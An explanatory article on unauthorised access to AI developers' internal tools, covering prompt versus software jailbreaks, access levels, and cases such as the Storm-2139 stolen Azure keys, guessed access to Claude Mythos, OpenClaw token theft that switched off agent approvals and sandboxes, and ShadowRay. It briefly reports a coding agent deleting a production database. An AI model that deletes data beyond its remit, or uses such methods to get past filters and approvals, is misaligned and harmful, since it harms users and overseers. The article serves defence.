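# Unauthorised access to AI developers' internal tools and code: how it happens and how it is prevented

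## What is a control interface, and what would it mean to jailbreak one?

A control interface is any software through which people or programs operate, inspect or change an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Most users use only the chat app, and its official version lets them do little beyond sending messages, attaching files and adjusting a few settings. Developers at an AI company use much more powerful interfaces, which together make up the company's internal tooling. These include dashboards for switching safety filters on or off, repositories that store the shared source code for the company's products and its edit history, release pipelines that automatically turn this code into the version users receive, and admin programs.

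Unauthorised access to such software takes two broad forms. A person may obtain a login or permission that opens the internal tools, or may use a modified client, which is a control interface that someone has altered or rebuilt to remove the official version's restrictions. A modified client is also called jailbroken control software, but that name is awkward because "jailbreak" has a different and better-known meaning in AI.

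### The parts of an AI system that someone could alter

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights determine what text the model produces in response to the text it receives, but they do nothing until other software loads and runs them. An AI product therefore has several parts that somebody could alter, and different control interfaces give access to them.

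| Part | What it does | Control interface that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's output | Training and fine-tuning services; the storage that holds the model files |
| Training code | Produces the weights from data | Code repository; the program that starts training runs |
| Serving code | Runs the model and carries messages in and out | Code repository and release pipeline |
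| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's message | A file in a repository, or a field in an admin dashboard |
| Filters | Screen messages and answers separately from the model | Admin dashboard or configuration file |
| Agent permissions | Set which tools and accounts the model may use | Settings page of the client, or an administrator's console |

Engineers use the term "control plane" for the part of a system that sets permissions and configuration, as opposed to the part that carries out its tasks. System prompts, filters and agent permissions mostly belong to the control plane.

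Many changes to how a model behaves are legitimate. A business that builds on another company's model normally writes its own system prompt. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes control over a model's parameters from control over its source code. It notes that an attacker can gain control over the parameters through public fine-tuning services or openly accessible weights, both of which developers offer on purpose. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and a customer who pays for it normally changes only a private copy of the model. The security problems that concern a developer's internal tools start when someone without permission changes the copy that serves other people, or reads what the developer meant to keep private.

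Changing a model's weights for a particular purpose takes data and computing time. Editing a system prompt takes much less effort because it is ordinary prose, and a new sentence can take effect in the next conversation.

### Two meanings of "jailbreak"

The term "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. Administrators of Unix computers could confine a program to one part of the file system, called a "jail", and the term may come from the tools that broke out of it. iPhone owners later popularised it as a name for removing the limits Apple builds into its phones, for instance to install software from outside the App Store. This kind of jailbreak changes the software and is a form of privilege escalation, which means gaining powers that the maker or administrator did not intend the user to have.

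In AI research the word usually refers to something else. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, through prompts, that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks and the defences against them, gives a formal version. Let $M$ be a model that its developer has trained to follow safety policies, and let $P_{harm}$ be a request that $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to the request, such as a rewording, and obtains a new prompt:

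$$P_j = T(P_{harm})$$

The model returns the response $R = M(P_j)$. The attack succeeds if the test $Judge(R, P_{harm})$ is true, meaning that the response fulfils the intent of the original request. The test uses the original request because the transformation may have hidden its intent in $P_j$.

The attack changes only the input to $M$, so the next customer gets the same model with the same rules. This is a *prompt jailbreak*, which gets a model to break its rules. A *software jailbreak* removes restrictions from a program. Developers counter prompt jailbreaks mainly with training and filters. To counter software jailbreaks, they need access controls on machines that the attacker does not own.

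White-box attacks are a case in between. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) separates black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and look at the outputs, from white-box attackers, who hold the weights and can prune individual neurons or intervene in the model's internal activity. Researchers call the white-box methods jailbreaks too, but these methods alter only the attacker's copy of the model. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model gains no power over the developer's service.

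### Can talking to a chatbot change its code?

A chat message ordinarily cannot change the model's weights or the company's code repository, because no step in handling the message writes to either. When a user presses "send", the app passes the message to the company's computers. The serving code there places the message after the system prompt and feeds the combined text to the model, which produces a reply piece by piece. The serving code then sends the reply back. If a user asks the chatbot to rewrite its own source code, it may reply with a page of plausible code, but this doesn't change the company's files.

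Developers can build systems that learn from conversations with users. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its exchanges with the public. According to NIST, users poisoned it in less than 24 hours and Microsoft took it down. Those users changed the model by talking to it, but they had no access to its code.

The more important exception today is the agent, an AI system that acts through tools as well as producing text. A coding agent can open files, edit them and run commands, using credentials it has been given. The surrounding software carries out what the model's output requests, so a chat message can lead to a change in a repository. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, refers to reports that a coding agent from the programming-tools company Replit had deleted a live production database. The agent had write access to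 that database, and without it the same command would have deleted nothing. NIST warns that an attacker can also use prompts to manipulate an agent's tools and may compromise the systems behind it. Answering the newcomer's question for a given product requires knowing which tools the model can use and whether they have write access.

A chatbot's own statements are poor evidence that a user has reached a control interface. Users sometimes report that a chatbot has "entered developer mode" after they told it to, but role-play is a familiar prompt-jailbreak technique, and the model has produced a line that fits the role. ChatGPT does have a feature called developer mode, which users switch on in their account settings, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. It connects the model to outside tools that the user selects, including tools that can write, and OpenAI labels it "powerful but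 dangerous". Write actions need the user's confirmation by default, and the software treats any tool without a read-only label as one that writes. A user can let ChatGPT remember an approval for the rest of a conversation, which OpenAI advises only for applications the user knows and trusts. Even with all of this on, the user has access only to the connected applications, not to OpenAI's own repositories.

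Claims to display source code deserve the same suspicion. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT may make up an answer even when asked whether it wrote a particular essay. Research on introspection in models doesn't support such claims either. In *concept injection* experiments, researchers plant a known concept in a model's internal activity and check whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method and found that models can report their internal states accurately, but not consistently. The same paper notes that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it learned to say so in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews several such experiments, calls the overall evidence mixed and any such ability narrow and unreliable.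 Even perfect insight into its own activity would not let a model see a file on another machine.

A chat can reveal the system prompt because that text is part of the model's input during the conversation. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. It also cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who recovered the internal width and one layer of commercial models by calculating them from the outputs of specially crafted queries, without relying on the models' descriptions of themselves.

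### Who is asking, and what may they do?

A client is a program that sends requests, such as the chat app, and a server is the program that answers them. Anyone with enough skill can alter the clients on their own phone or laptop. The server runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can enforce a rule there even if a user has altered the client.

The server must check who is making each request (authentication) and what they are allowed to do (authorisation). IDPro, a professional body for identity management, illustrates authorisation with a shared folder that the marketing department can read and write to, the IT department can only read, and no one else can access. If an IT employee logs in correctly and then tries to edit a file, the server should still refuse the edit.

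Programs usually authenticate with a token, a string that they present in place of a password. (In AI, "token" also means a fragment of text that a model processes.) *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, explains why tokens replaced giving one's password to every application that asked for it. A user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too, and a break-in at any application exposed everything the password protected. An access token has a scope, the list of things it permits, and a lifetime, after which it stops working. A token that only permits reading a calendar is of little use to a thief who wants to delete files, but one with a broad scope and a long lifetime is almost as useful to a thief as a password.

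Single sign-on lets people use one login for several services, so they have fewer passwords to remember and the company can lock out a former employee in one place. The shared login only establishes who somebody is, so each service must still check what that person is allowed to do. Outsiders reached OpenAI's private code through an ordinary chat account, which should have given them access only to the chat service.

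### One line and six levels of access

Incidents involving internal tools differ most in how much access the intruder gained. They can be compared using six levels of access: use, read, propose, merge, release, and change in production. In a hypothetical example, someone wants to remove the line "Refer questions about doses to a pharmacist" from the system prompt of a pharmacy chain's chat assistant.

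A person with *use* access has a customer's account and can try to prompt the assistant to disobey the line. This is a prompt jailbreak, and its direct effect ends with that conversation. The team that trains the model and maintains the filters should prevent it.

With *read* access, the person can open the file that holds the line, along with its history and the code around it. The repository's owner should prevent this by keeping the access list short. System prompts leak through chat anyway, so the company shouldn't rely on the line staying secret. Exposing the surrounding code is worse, because it can show how the filters work and may contain credentials left there by mistake.

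*Propose* means opening a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that takes effect only when someone merges it. The pull request here deletes one line, and customers notice nothing while it waits. A reviewer should ask why the line has to go and reject the change. Anyone can open a pull request on many public repositories, so access at this level is not by itself a sign of a break-in. Coding agents often work at this level too. One of OpenAI's sample instructions for developer mode tells the model to open a pull request and not to push directly to "main", the version from which a team normally releases. The model can fail to follow this because it is only a written instruction.

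To *merge* a change is to make it part of the main version, and the server can enforce the rule at this step. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a repository's administrators on the code-hosting service can require a set number of approvals from people with write permission, or approval from a designated owner of the code. GitHub blocks the merge with an error if a review is pending or a reviewer has asked for changes. Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements* adds that organisations often require automated tests before a merge too. The pharmacy's reviewers should therefore be able to stop the deletion, but the settings leave some room for error. When the reviewer who objected is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection. Cancelling old approvals after new edits is optional, and if the option is off, an approval for a harmless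 edit may carry over to a different one.

*Release* sends the merged version to customers through the pipeline. First, the pipeline should test the new assistant with a few questions about doses and halt if the answers no longer mention a pharmacist. The person responsible for the release should also be able to halt it. Whoever controls the pipeline can, in principle, ship something other than what the reviewers approved.

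*Change in production* means editing the live system. An administrator opens the dashboard, deletes the line and saves, and every customer from then on talks to an assistant without it. Companies keep this power for emergencies, when waiting for a review would prolong the harm. But it also bypasses every reviewer and test in the earlier steps. The 2025 alterations to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, are an example of what can follow when a prompt change skips review. The dashboard should require a second person's approval. Without that, the only remaining check is someone reading the log afterwards, if there is one. Under the UK's code of practice on AI security, developers should record changes to system prompts and make that record accessible, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025).

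An intruder does not have to gain these levels of access in order. A stolen administrator token may allow changes in production without any access to the repository, and a contractor may have permission to merge code but not to release it. The important facts in each case are which levels the person's credentials opened and who could still refuse the person's changes.

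## What can a modified client do that the official one cannot?

A modified client can send any request its owner knows how to write, including requests the official version has no button for. Whether a request succeeds depends on the server, because anyone who modifies the client can bypass a check that exists only there.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's app has an "Edit instructions" button for staff and hides it from customers. A customer with some programming skill can rebuild the app with the button showing. If the server saves edits from any logged-in account, this customer, who was given only use access, can now change the assistant in production. The server can prevent this by checking what the account is allowed to do before saving the edit, in which case the customer gets an error message.

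Security engineers call this mistake *client-side enforcement of server-side security*. It is number 602 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. *CWE-602* defines it as a server relying on the client to carry out a check meant to protect the server. In the entry's example, people use a program to change their address. The client sends a name and password, then sends the new address only if the login succeeds. The server handles the login and the address change separately, and its programmers assumed that nobody would reach the second step without passing the first. Someone who deletes the login step from their own copy of the client can therefore change another person's address.

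MITRE advises developers to repeat on the server every security check that the client makes. It still sees some use for the client's checks, because they alert honest users to mistakes before anything leaves the machine and save the server a little work. They can also help to expose an intruder, since a request that the official client would have rejected may have come from a different client.

The weakness is old, but developers keep introducing it. MITRE cites a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial control products from ten manufacturers, several of whom had left authentication to the client. GCVE's vulnerability database lists 285 flaws under *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, some of them from 2026.

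For an AI product, the restrictions that a user might remove from a client include these:

| Restriction in the official client | What a modified client can do | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a feature from ordinary accounts | Send the request anyway | Whether the server checks the account's permissions |
| Offers a short list of models | Ask for a model that is not on the list | Whether the server checks which models the account may use |
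| Screens prompts before sending them | Send the prompt unscreened | Whether the provider also runs filters on its own machines |
| Limits the number of messages | Keep sending | Whether the server keeps its own count |
| Asks the user before an agent edits a file | Let the agent edit without asking | For files on the user's own computer, nothing on the provider's side |

The confirmation step before an agent edits a file mainly protects the user. People who remove it put their own files at risk, and the provider loses little. If the agent also holds credentials for an employer's repository, the employer is also at risk and needs a rule on the repository's server, such as required approval before a merge.

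### What the software on a user's machine reveals

Users can read a client as well as change it. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Customers install Claude Code on their own computers, while the model behind it runs on servers elsewhere. Anthropic blamed a packaging error and said the publication was not a breach.

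Packaging is the step that gathers a program's files into the version customers download. Developers often compress the code first, which removes the comments and shortens the names that make it readable. They may also keep a companion file that links the compressed version back to the original to help them trace bugs. If this file is included in the download by mistake, anyone who downloads the program can read code the company meant to keep private.

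A client's source code shows which checks the client makes and which server addresses it contacts. It may also contain features that are built but not yet switched on, and standing instructions that the client adds to the model's input. It does not contain the model's weights or the filters that run on the provider's machines, since neither is part of the download. People could already learn much of what the source code contains by recording the traffic that the client sends from their own computer and by studying its compressed code.

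On the six levels, this gave the whole public read access to one client. It did not let anyone use the model without an account, or merge or release a change to Anthropic's copy. It did make a modified Claude Code easier to build, but that should matter little to the provider if its servers check every request. OpenAI had deliberately published the source of its own coding client, Codex CLI, a year earlier. The accident would have been far more serious if the code had contained a working password or key. The missing control was a check before release that the package contained only the files customers needed.

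### Storm-2139 and the client called de3u

A custom client was central to the operation that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Most public information about the operation comes from Microsoft, which is suing the people it holds responsible, and no court has yet tested the details.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, through its cloud service Azure OpenAI. The customers are mostly businesses whose own programs connect to the service through an API, a set of requests it accepts from other software. A program can authenticate with an API key, which works much like the tokens described earlier, so anyone with a customer's key can send requests in that customer's name from any program.

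Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that in late July 2024 the company discovered people using customers' keys to generate prohibited images, and that its investigation showed the keys were stolen. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told the court that it did not know exactly how the thieves had obtained all the keys, but its blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* attributes the access to credentials "scraped from public sources". This is plausible for at least some of the keys, because programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run software that searches for them.

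The operation used two programs, according to Microsoft. The first was de3u, a client with a simple form that let users describe an image and choose its settings without writing code. Its makers built it from an open-source package rather than by altering a Microsoft app. The second was a proxy server that passed de3u's requests to Azure and returned the results. The requests carried stolen keys, so users did not need an Azure account. Microsoft says that the proxy also logged users' prompts and saved copies of the images to a computer in Virginia. The system could replace the hidden data that marked an image as the product of Microsoft's service with other data.

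Microsoft divides the people involved into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the images. It alleges that users made thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Each request was charged to the customers whose keys the group had taken.

The size of the business is much less certain. One tip to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* reports a message about a Discord server where someone offered Azure access for over $100. Microsoft suspects that several people who wrote to its lawyers were group members trying to shift the blame, so their figures are weak evidence.

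Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). The case began under seal and became public in January 2025 (Akin Gump, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*). By then the judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the group allegedly relied on. The amended complaint of 27 February 2025 named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft said it had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, whom it left unnamed to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and that it was preparing referrals to the police in several countries.

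The public record shows no outcome so far. Law360's page on the case lists no judgment. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a history of the company's actions against cybercrime that runs to June 2026, says the suit led to the seizure of the group's domains but mentions no judgment or arrest. It reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned any in this one.

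### Did the group alter the service?

Microsoft's specific allegations don't support the conclusion that the group changed DALL·E or the code around it, though more general descriptions could easily give that impression. Microsoft wrote in its blog post that members of the group "altered the capabilities of these services", and it makes the same claim in the complaint. CyberScoop described the product as access to "jailbroken" AI tools.

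Microsoft divides the requests its service accepts into three kinds. Control plane requests create and manage a customer's resources, a second kind uploads files or starts fine-tuning, and a third gets output from a model. The image requests were of the third kind. Microsoft does not allege that anyone changed the model's weights, the serving code or the filters. The stolen keys may also have worked for fine-tuning requests, but nobody has accused the group of making any.

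The filters ran on Microsoft's machines, so a modified client could not delete them. Microsoft says that a set of classification models checks both the prompt and the result for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each on four levels of severity. By default, the service also rewrites image prompts to make them safer. Microsoft alleges that de3u was designed to prevent this rewriting, and that it showed the user when the service had refused a prompt. The user could then try different wordings until one passed, which is a prompt jailbreak assisted by software. The proxy logged refusals, which is evidence that the filters were still working.

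Some of the allegations do come closer to an alteration. Microsoft says de3u sent requests through undocumented parts of its API and let users change settings that technical controls should have protected, including the address to which the service delivered its results. If so, Microsoft's servers accepted requests the company had meant to rule out, and a missing or weak check on the server may be partly to blame. The complaint gives too little detail to settle this. Microsoft also had a legal reason to stress the technical side, because one of its claims rests on a copyright law against circumventing access controls, and it seeks damages for at least 2,500 instances.

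Even if every allegation is true, the group changed only who could send requests, what those requests contained and where the images went. Other Azure customers still had the same model with the same filters. The case therefore belongs at the level of use, although through other people's accounts. Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen or switch off the filters for their own accounts, and a key stolen from a customer who had done so would presumably have come with the looser settings. Microsoft doesn't allege that this happened.

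The attack worked because the service treated anyone who held a valid key as the customer. De3u made the stolen keys easier to use, but it could not have worked without one. Microsoft cancelled and replaced the keys, and it believes that the group would otherwise have carried on beyond September 2024. It advised customers to use API keys in finished products only if they replaced them regularly, and preferably to switch to a login system that ties each request to an identity and a role.

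### Claude Mythos Preview and the guessed address

An official interface can also restrict people by not showing them where something is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, an AFP report in Daily Sabah, gives their number as 40 technology firms.

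On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model too. They met in a private Discord channel for finding out about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web, and they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. VKTR says they reportedly gained access on the day of the public announcement.

The group that gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos seems to have needed a contractor's access and a correct guess about where the model was. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member had access through a job as a contractor for Anthropic. The group then guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked in an earlier theft of data from Mercor, an AI training startup. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that this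 knowledge was about the names Anthropic had given to earlier models. Nobody has reported that the group used a modified client or broke any encryption.

Anthropic has confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning computer systems set aside for outside contractors. The Next Web reports that the company also said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that environment. Techopedia notes that Anthropic had not said when the access took place or whether anyone had removed data. The contractor's role and the guess both come from Bloomberg's reporting, so the many articles that repeat them are not independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware states as fact several things that Fortune attributes to Bloomberg, and it suggests that the group may have reached other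 unreleased models.

If the reports are right, the vendor environment probably authenticated the contractor correctly but did not check whether the contractor's account had approval to use Mythos. The contractor may instead have had approval and shared it with friends, but this is less likely because an approved person would already have known where to find the model, and the group would not have needed to guess. The environment most likely lacked a list of approved accounts for the server to check before answering each request.

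It is easy to see why a developer might leave out such a check. An address that appears on no menu and in no public document can seem private, and for a while nobody without permission may visit it. But people choose names by habit. Imagine a company whose addresses combine one of 5 product names, one of 20 version numbers and one of 4 release labels. An outsider who knows the pattern has only

$$5 \times 20 \times 4 = 400$$

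addresses to try, which a simple program could do in minutes. By comparison, an Azure API key consists of 52 random letters and digits, according to Microsoft. Even with letters of a single case there are $36^{52}$ possible keys, or about $10^{81}$, and no computer could try a meaningful share of them.

A long random address would be hard to guess but still a poor access control. Every legitimate user needs the same address, and it ends up in browser histories, server logs and emails to colleagues. If a user leaves the company, the administrator can't revoke that person's access without changing the address for everyone. The address also doesn't identify who is using it. A secret key has some of the same weaknesses, as the Azure customers found, but each customer has a separate key, so the provider can cancel one without affecting the others.

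The Mythos case was also one of unauthorised use. None of the reports claims that the group obtained the model's weights, read Anthropic's code or changed the model for anyone else. It was more serious than ordinary unpaid use because Anthropic had restricted the model over what users could do with it. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used it for cyberattacks, and Fortune wrote on 23 April that the group's members still had access. They reportedly gave the model simple jobs, such as building websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. A monitor that looked only for dangerous prompts would have flagged nothing, but comparing the accounts using Mythos with those approved for it could have exposed the group on the first day.

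## Why can a control panel be turned against the safeguards it manages?

An intruder can turn a control panel against its safeguards when a single credential gives access to both everyday commands and the rules that limit them. Someone who steals that credential can change the rules instead of having to find a way round them.

Suppose the pharmacy chain also runs an agent that reorders stock, and a manager must approve any order above £500. A thief who steals the token that places orders must keep each order to £500 or less to avoid the manager, unless the token can also edit the agent's settings. In that case, the thief can first raise the limit to £50,000. Every order up to that amount then complies with the rule, so a monitor that looks only for broken rules will find nothing.

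The difference can be put more exactly. Let $P$ be the current settings and $A(P)$ the set of actions they allow. A credential that can only issue commands gives its holder $A(P)$. One that can also edit the settings gives its holder every action that any available settings $P'$ would allow:

$$\bigcup_{P'} A(P')$$

Stricter settings make the first set smaller, but they have no effect on the second.

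An agent's settings often include a sandbox as well as approvals, the confirmation steps described earlier. A sandbox is a closed-off part of the computer where the agent's commands run, so that a harmful command can't damage the rest. Owners sometimes have good reasons to loosen either safeguard, so the panel has to let them.

### OpenClaw and the link that gave away a token

OpenClaw, formerly known as Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. It appeared in November 2025. By early February 2026, more than 149,000 people had starred (roughly, bookmarked) its GitHub repository, according to The Hacker News (2026).

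OpenClaw's gateway is the program on the user's machine that runs the agent and applies its settings. The Control UI is a browser dashboard that sends instructions to the gateway. After a user logged in, the browser kept a token that the dashboard could present to the gateway from then on.

Mav Levin, a researcher at the security company depthfirst, found that a single click on a malicious link could give this token to a stranger. The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, came from three decisions about what to trust.

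The dashboard took its gateway's address from the link that opened it, without checking the address or requiring the user to confirm it. Whoever wrote the link could therefore choose where the dashboard connected. As soon as the page loaded, the dashboard sent the user's stored token to that address, although the token was meant to identify the user to only one particular gateway. An attacker could therefore receive the equivalent of a password while the user saw only a page opening.

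The third decision made the theft so damaging because the token's scopes covered administration and approvals as well as ordinary commands. The attacker could use the token to connect to the victim's real gateway, switch off the confirmation step and move the agent's commands out of the sandbox onto the computer itself. After that, the attacker could run any command there that the gateway could. Levin told The Hacker News that the whole sequence took milliseconds after the victim visited the page.

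The attack reached "change in production", one of the six levels of access, but only for one person's assistant at a time. The attacker gained no power over OpenClaw's repository, other users' copies or the company whose model the assistant used.

### Why the usual protections did not help

Users could set the gateway to accept connections only from the computer it ran on, but an attacker could still reach it through the user's browser, which ran on the same computer and also loaded pages from strangers. "The victim's browser acts as the bridge", according to the project's own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026). The dashboard gave away the token through an outgoing connection, and a malicious page open in the browser could then connect to the gateway from inside the machine. Browsers identify the website that starts a connection of this kind, but OpenClaw's server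 did not check which website it was.

The sandbox and the approvals did not help either, because the attacker was giving orders through the panel that controls them. Levin pointed out that these defences were meant to contain a misbehaving model, for instance after a *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. He thought users might expect them to limit this attack too.

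The flaw received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 under CVSS, the standard scoring system. CVSS adds a number for the damage an attack can do to a number for how easy it is. In this case an attacker could do serious harm to the secrecy, integrity and availability of the victim's system, and each of these has a weight of 0.56:

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.56)^3\right) \approx 5.87$$

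$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 2.84$$

The total is 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. The last factor is 0.62 because a victim has to click on something. If the attack needed no click, the factor would be 0.85 and the score would be 9.8. The score doesn't depend on how many people run the software or whether anyone has attacked it.

### The fix and what it left in place

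OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January 2026. The dashboard now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. This deals with the first two decisions, since the dashboard no longer sends the token to a stranger's address without the user's agreement. The advisory mentions no change to the third, so someone who stole the token by another route could presumably still use it to access the safety settings.

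Two advisories in a database published by GitLab, a code-hosting company, describe other routes. According to *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp*, OpenClaw's Mac app put the gateway's token and password into the dashboard's web address until version 2026.3.7. The dashboard then saved the token in the browser, where scripts could read it. According to *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026), the process for setting up a remote connection accepted gateway addresses it had discovered without asking the user to confirm that they were trustworthy. This was much the same mistake as in January, in a different part of the program.

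Limiting a token's permissions helps only if the server decides what they are. OpenClaw has separate scopes for separate powers. But in another case of client-side enforcement, versions before 2026.3.31 let a client using one login mode declare its own scopes and so make itself an administrator (GCVE, *CVE-2026-41404*, 2026).

The maintainers have an argument for a powerful token. Under what they call a *trusted-operator model*, anyone who has logged in to the gateway counts as its owner, and owners should be able to change whatever they like on their own machines. A second token for the safety settings wouldn't have helped much if the browser had stored it beside the first, because the same attack might have taken both. But the gateway could have required something that a web page can't supply, such as a confirmation typed on the machine itself, before it loosened a safeguard. The owner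 would have kept full control, with only a small delay on rare occasions.

### Did anyone use the OpenClaw flaw?

There is little public evidence that attackers exploited the OpenClaw vulnerability. On 3 February 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded that a demonstration of the attack was public, but not that anyone had used it on a victim (GCVE, *CVE-2026-25253*, 2026). A day later the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) also reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. It advised people who had visited untrusted sites with an old version to replace their tokens as well as update. This is sensible because updating doesn't revoke a stolen token.

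On 19 February, the security company VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reports the listing but does not identify a victim, attacker or method. In October, a statistical model forecast about a 24% chance of exploitation attempts within the next 30 days, but this does not show that any attacks took place.

There is better evidence of attacks on OpenClaw in general than of the stolen-token attack. Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* refers to researchers who put decoy installations on the internet with the default settings and saw attempted attacks within minutes. Flare sells security services, and these attempts did not necessarily involve the January flaw. Somebody has probably used the stolen-token attack, given the public demonstrations, but nobody has published a case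 that outsiders could check.

### Ray, a dashboard with no login

OpenClaw had one credential that gave its holder too much power. Ray, an older and more widely used program, let people give it commands without a credential.

Ray, developed by the company Anyscale, is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across a cluster of computers. Users submit a program, called a job, and Ray runs it on the cluster. Until late 2025, Ray did not check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach its dashboard over a network could run code on the cluster.

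The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported this as a vulnerability, together with other flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed the others in version 2.8.1 but disputed this one, calling it a feature, according to TechTarget. The flaw, CVE-2023-48022, has a severity score of 9.8 because an attacker can exploit it without anyone clicking on anything. The US government's National Vulnerability Database still labels it "Disputed", and its entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), gives Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside "a strictly controlled network environment".

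Attackers found many Ray clusters outside such environments. In March 2024, researchers at Oligo, a company that sells protection against this kind of attack, reported a campaign they called ShadowRay. They said intruders had compromised thousands of servers, stealing passwords and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

In November 2025, the same company described a second campaign by different attackers. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) says it may have started in September 2024. The intruders submitted jobs through open dashboards, then used Ray's scheduling to run their programs on every machine in a cluster. They took only about 60% of the processing power, apparently to avoid notice, and used captured clusters to look for others. One cluster had over a thousand machines and would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent.

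Closing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. They kept their programs in a public repository, which the hosting site removed on 5 November. By 10 November they had a new one on GitHub. When GitHub blocked their account a week later, they opened another within two hours.

An AI developer may lose more from exposed code and models than from stolen computing time. Lumelsky and Elbaz found one server with access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, and other machines that held database passwords and the weights of private models. The intruders could read such files and, in principle, alter them. The researchers don't report that anyone changed a model, and most of the activity they describe is consistent with intruders who wanted to make money from mining.

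The researchers put the number of exposed servers at more than 200,000 in one passage and more than 230,000 in another, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The total includes decoys set up by researchers, and nobody knows how much of the increase consists of real clusters. An exposed server is also not necessarily a compromised one. The individual cases are stronger evidence, because the researchers could see the attackers' jobs in the dashboards' histories.

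### Was Ray at fault, or the people who exposed it?

Anyscale's argument has some merit. Ray exists to run submitted code, so a report that it does so could be describing a program that works. Its documentation told users to enforce security outside the cluster, for example with a firewall that blocks connections from the internet. Attackers scanning the internet for open dashboards could not have reached an organisation that had followed this advice properly.

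Critics reply that many users don't follow it, and that a developer can foresee this. Lumelsky and Elbaz add that because the flaw was disputed, users had no corrected version to install, so a company could keep all its software up to date and still run an open dashboard. They also warn that security scanners may miss attacks that use Ray as its makers intended.

Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, weakened the argument for relying on trusted networks, because it affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops, even if they had exposed nothing to the internet. Ray tried to reject requests from web pages by checking a label that browsers use to identify themselves, but in Firefox and Safari a page could change the label. Combined with a known way around the browser's separation of websites, this let a malicious page or advertisement run commands on the developer's machine. As with OpenClaw,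 the attacker's request got past the network boundary through the developer's own browser.

Anyscale fixed this flaw in Ray 2.52.0, in November 2025, but attackers later used it against older versions. On 17 August 2026, CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws known to be under attack and gave federal agencies three days to patch Ray or stop running it, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports. The evidence of real attacks is therefore much stronger for Ray than for OpenClaw.

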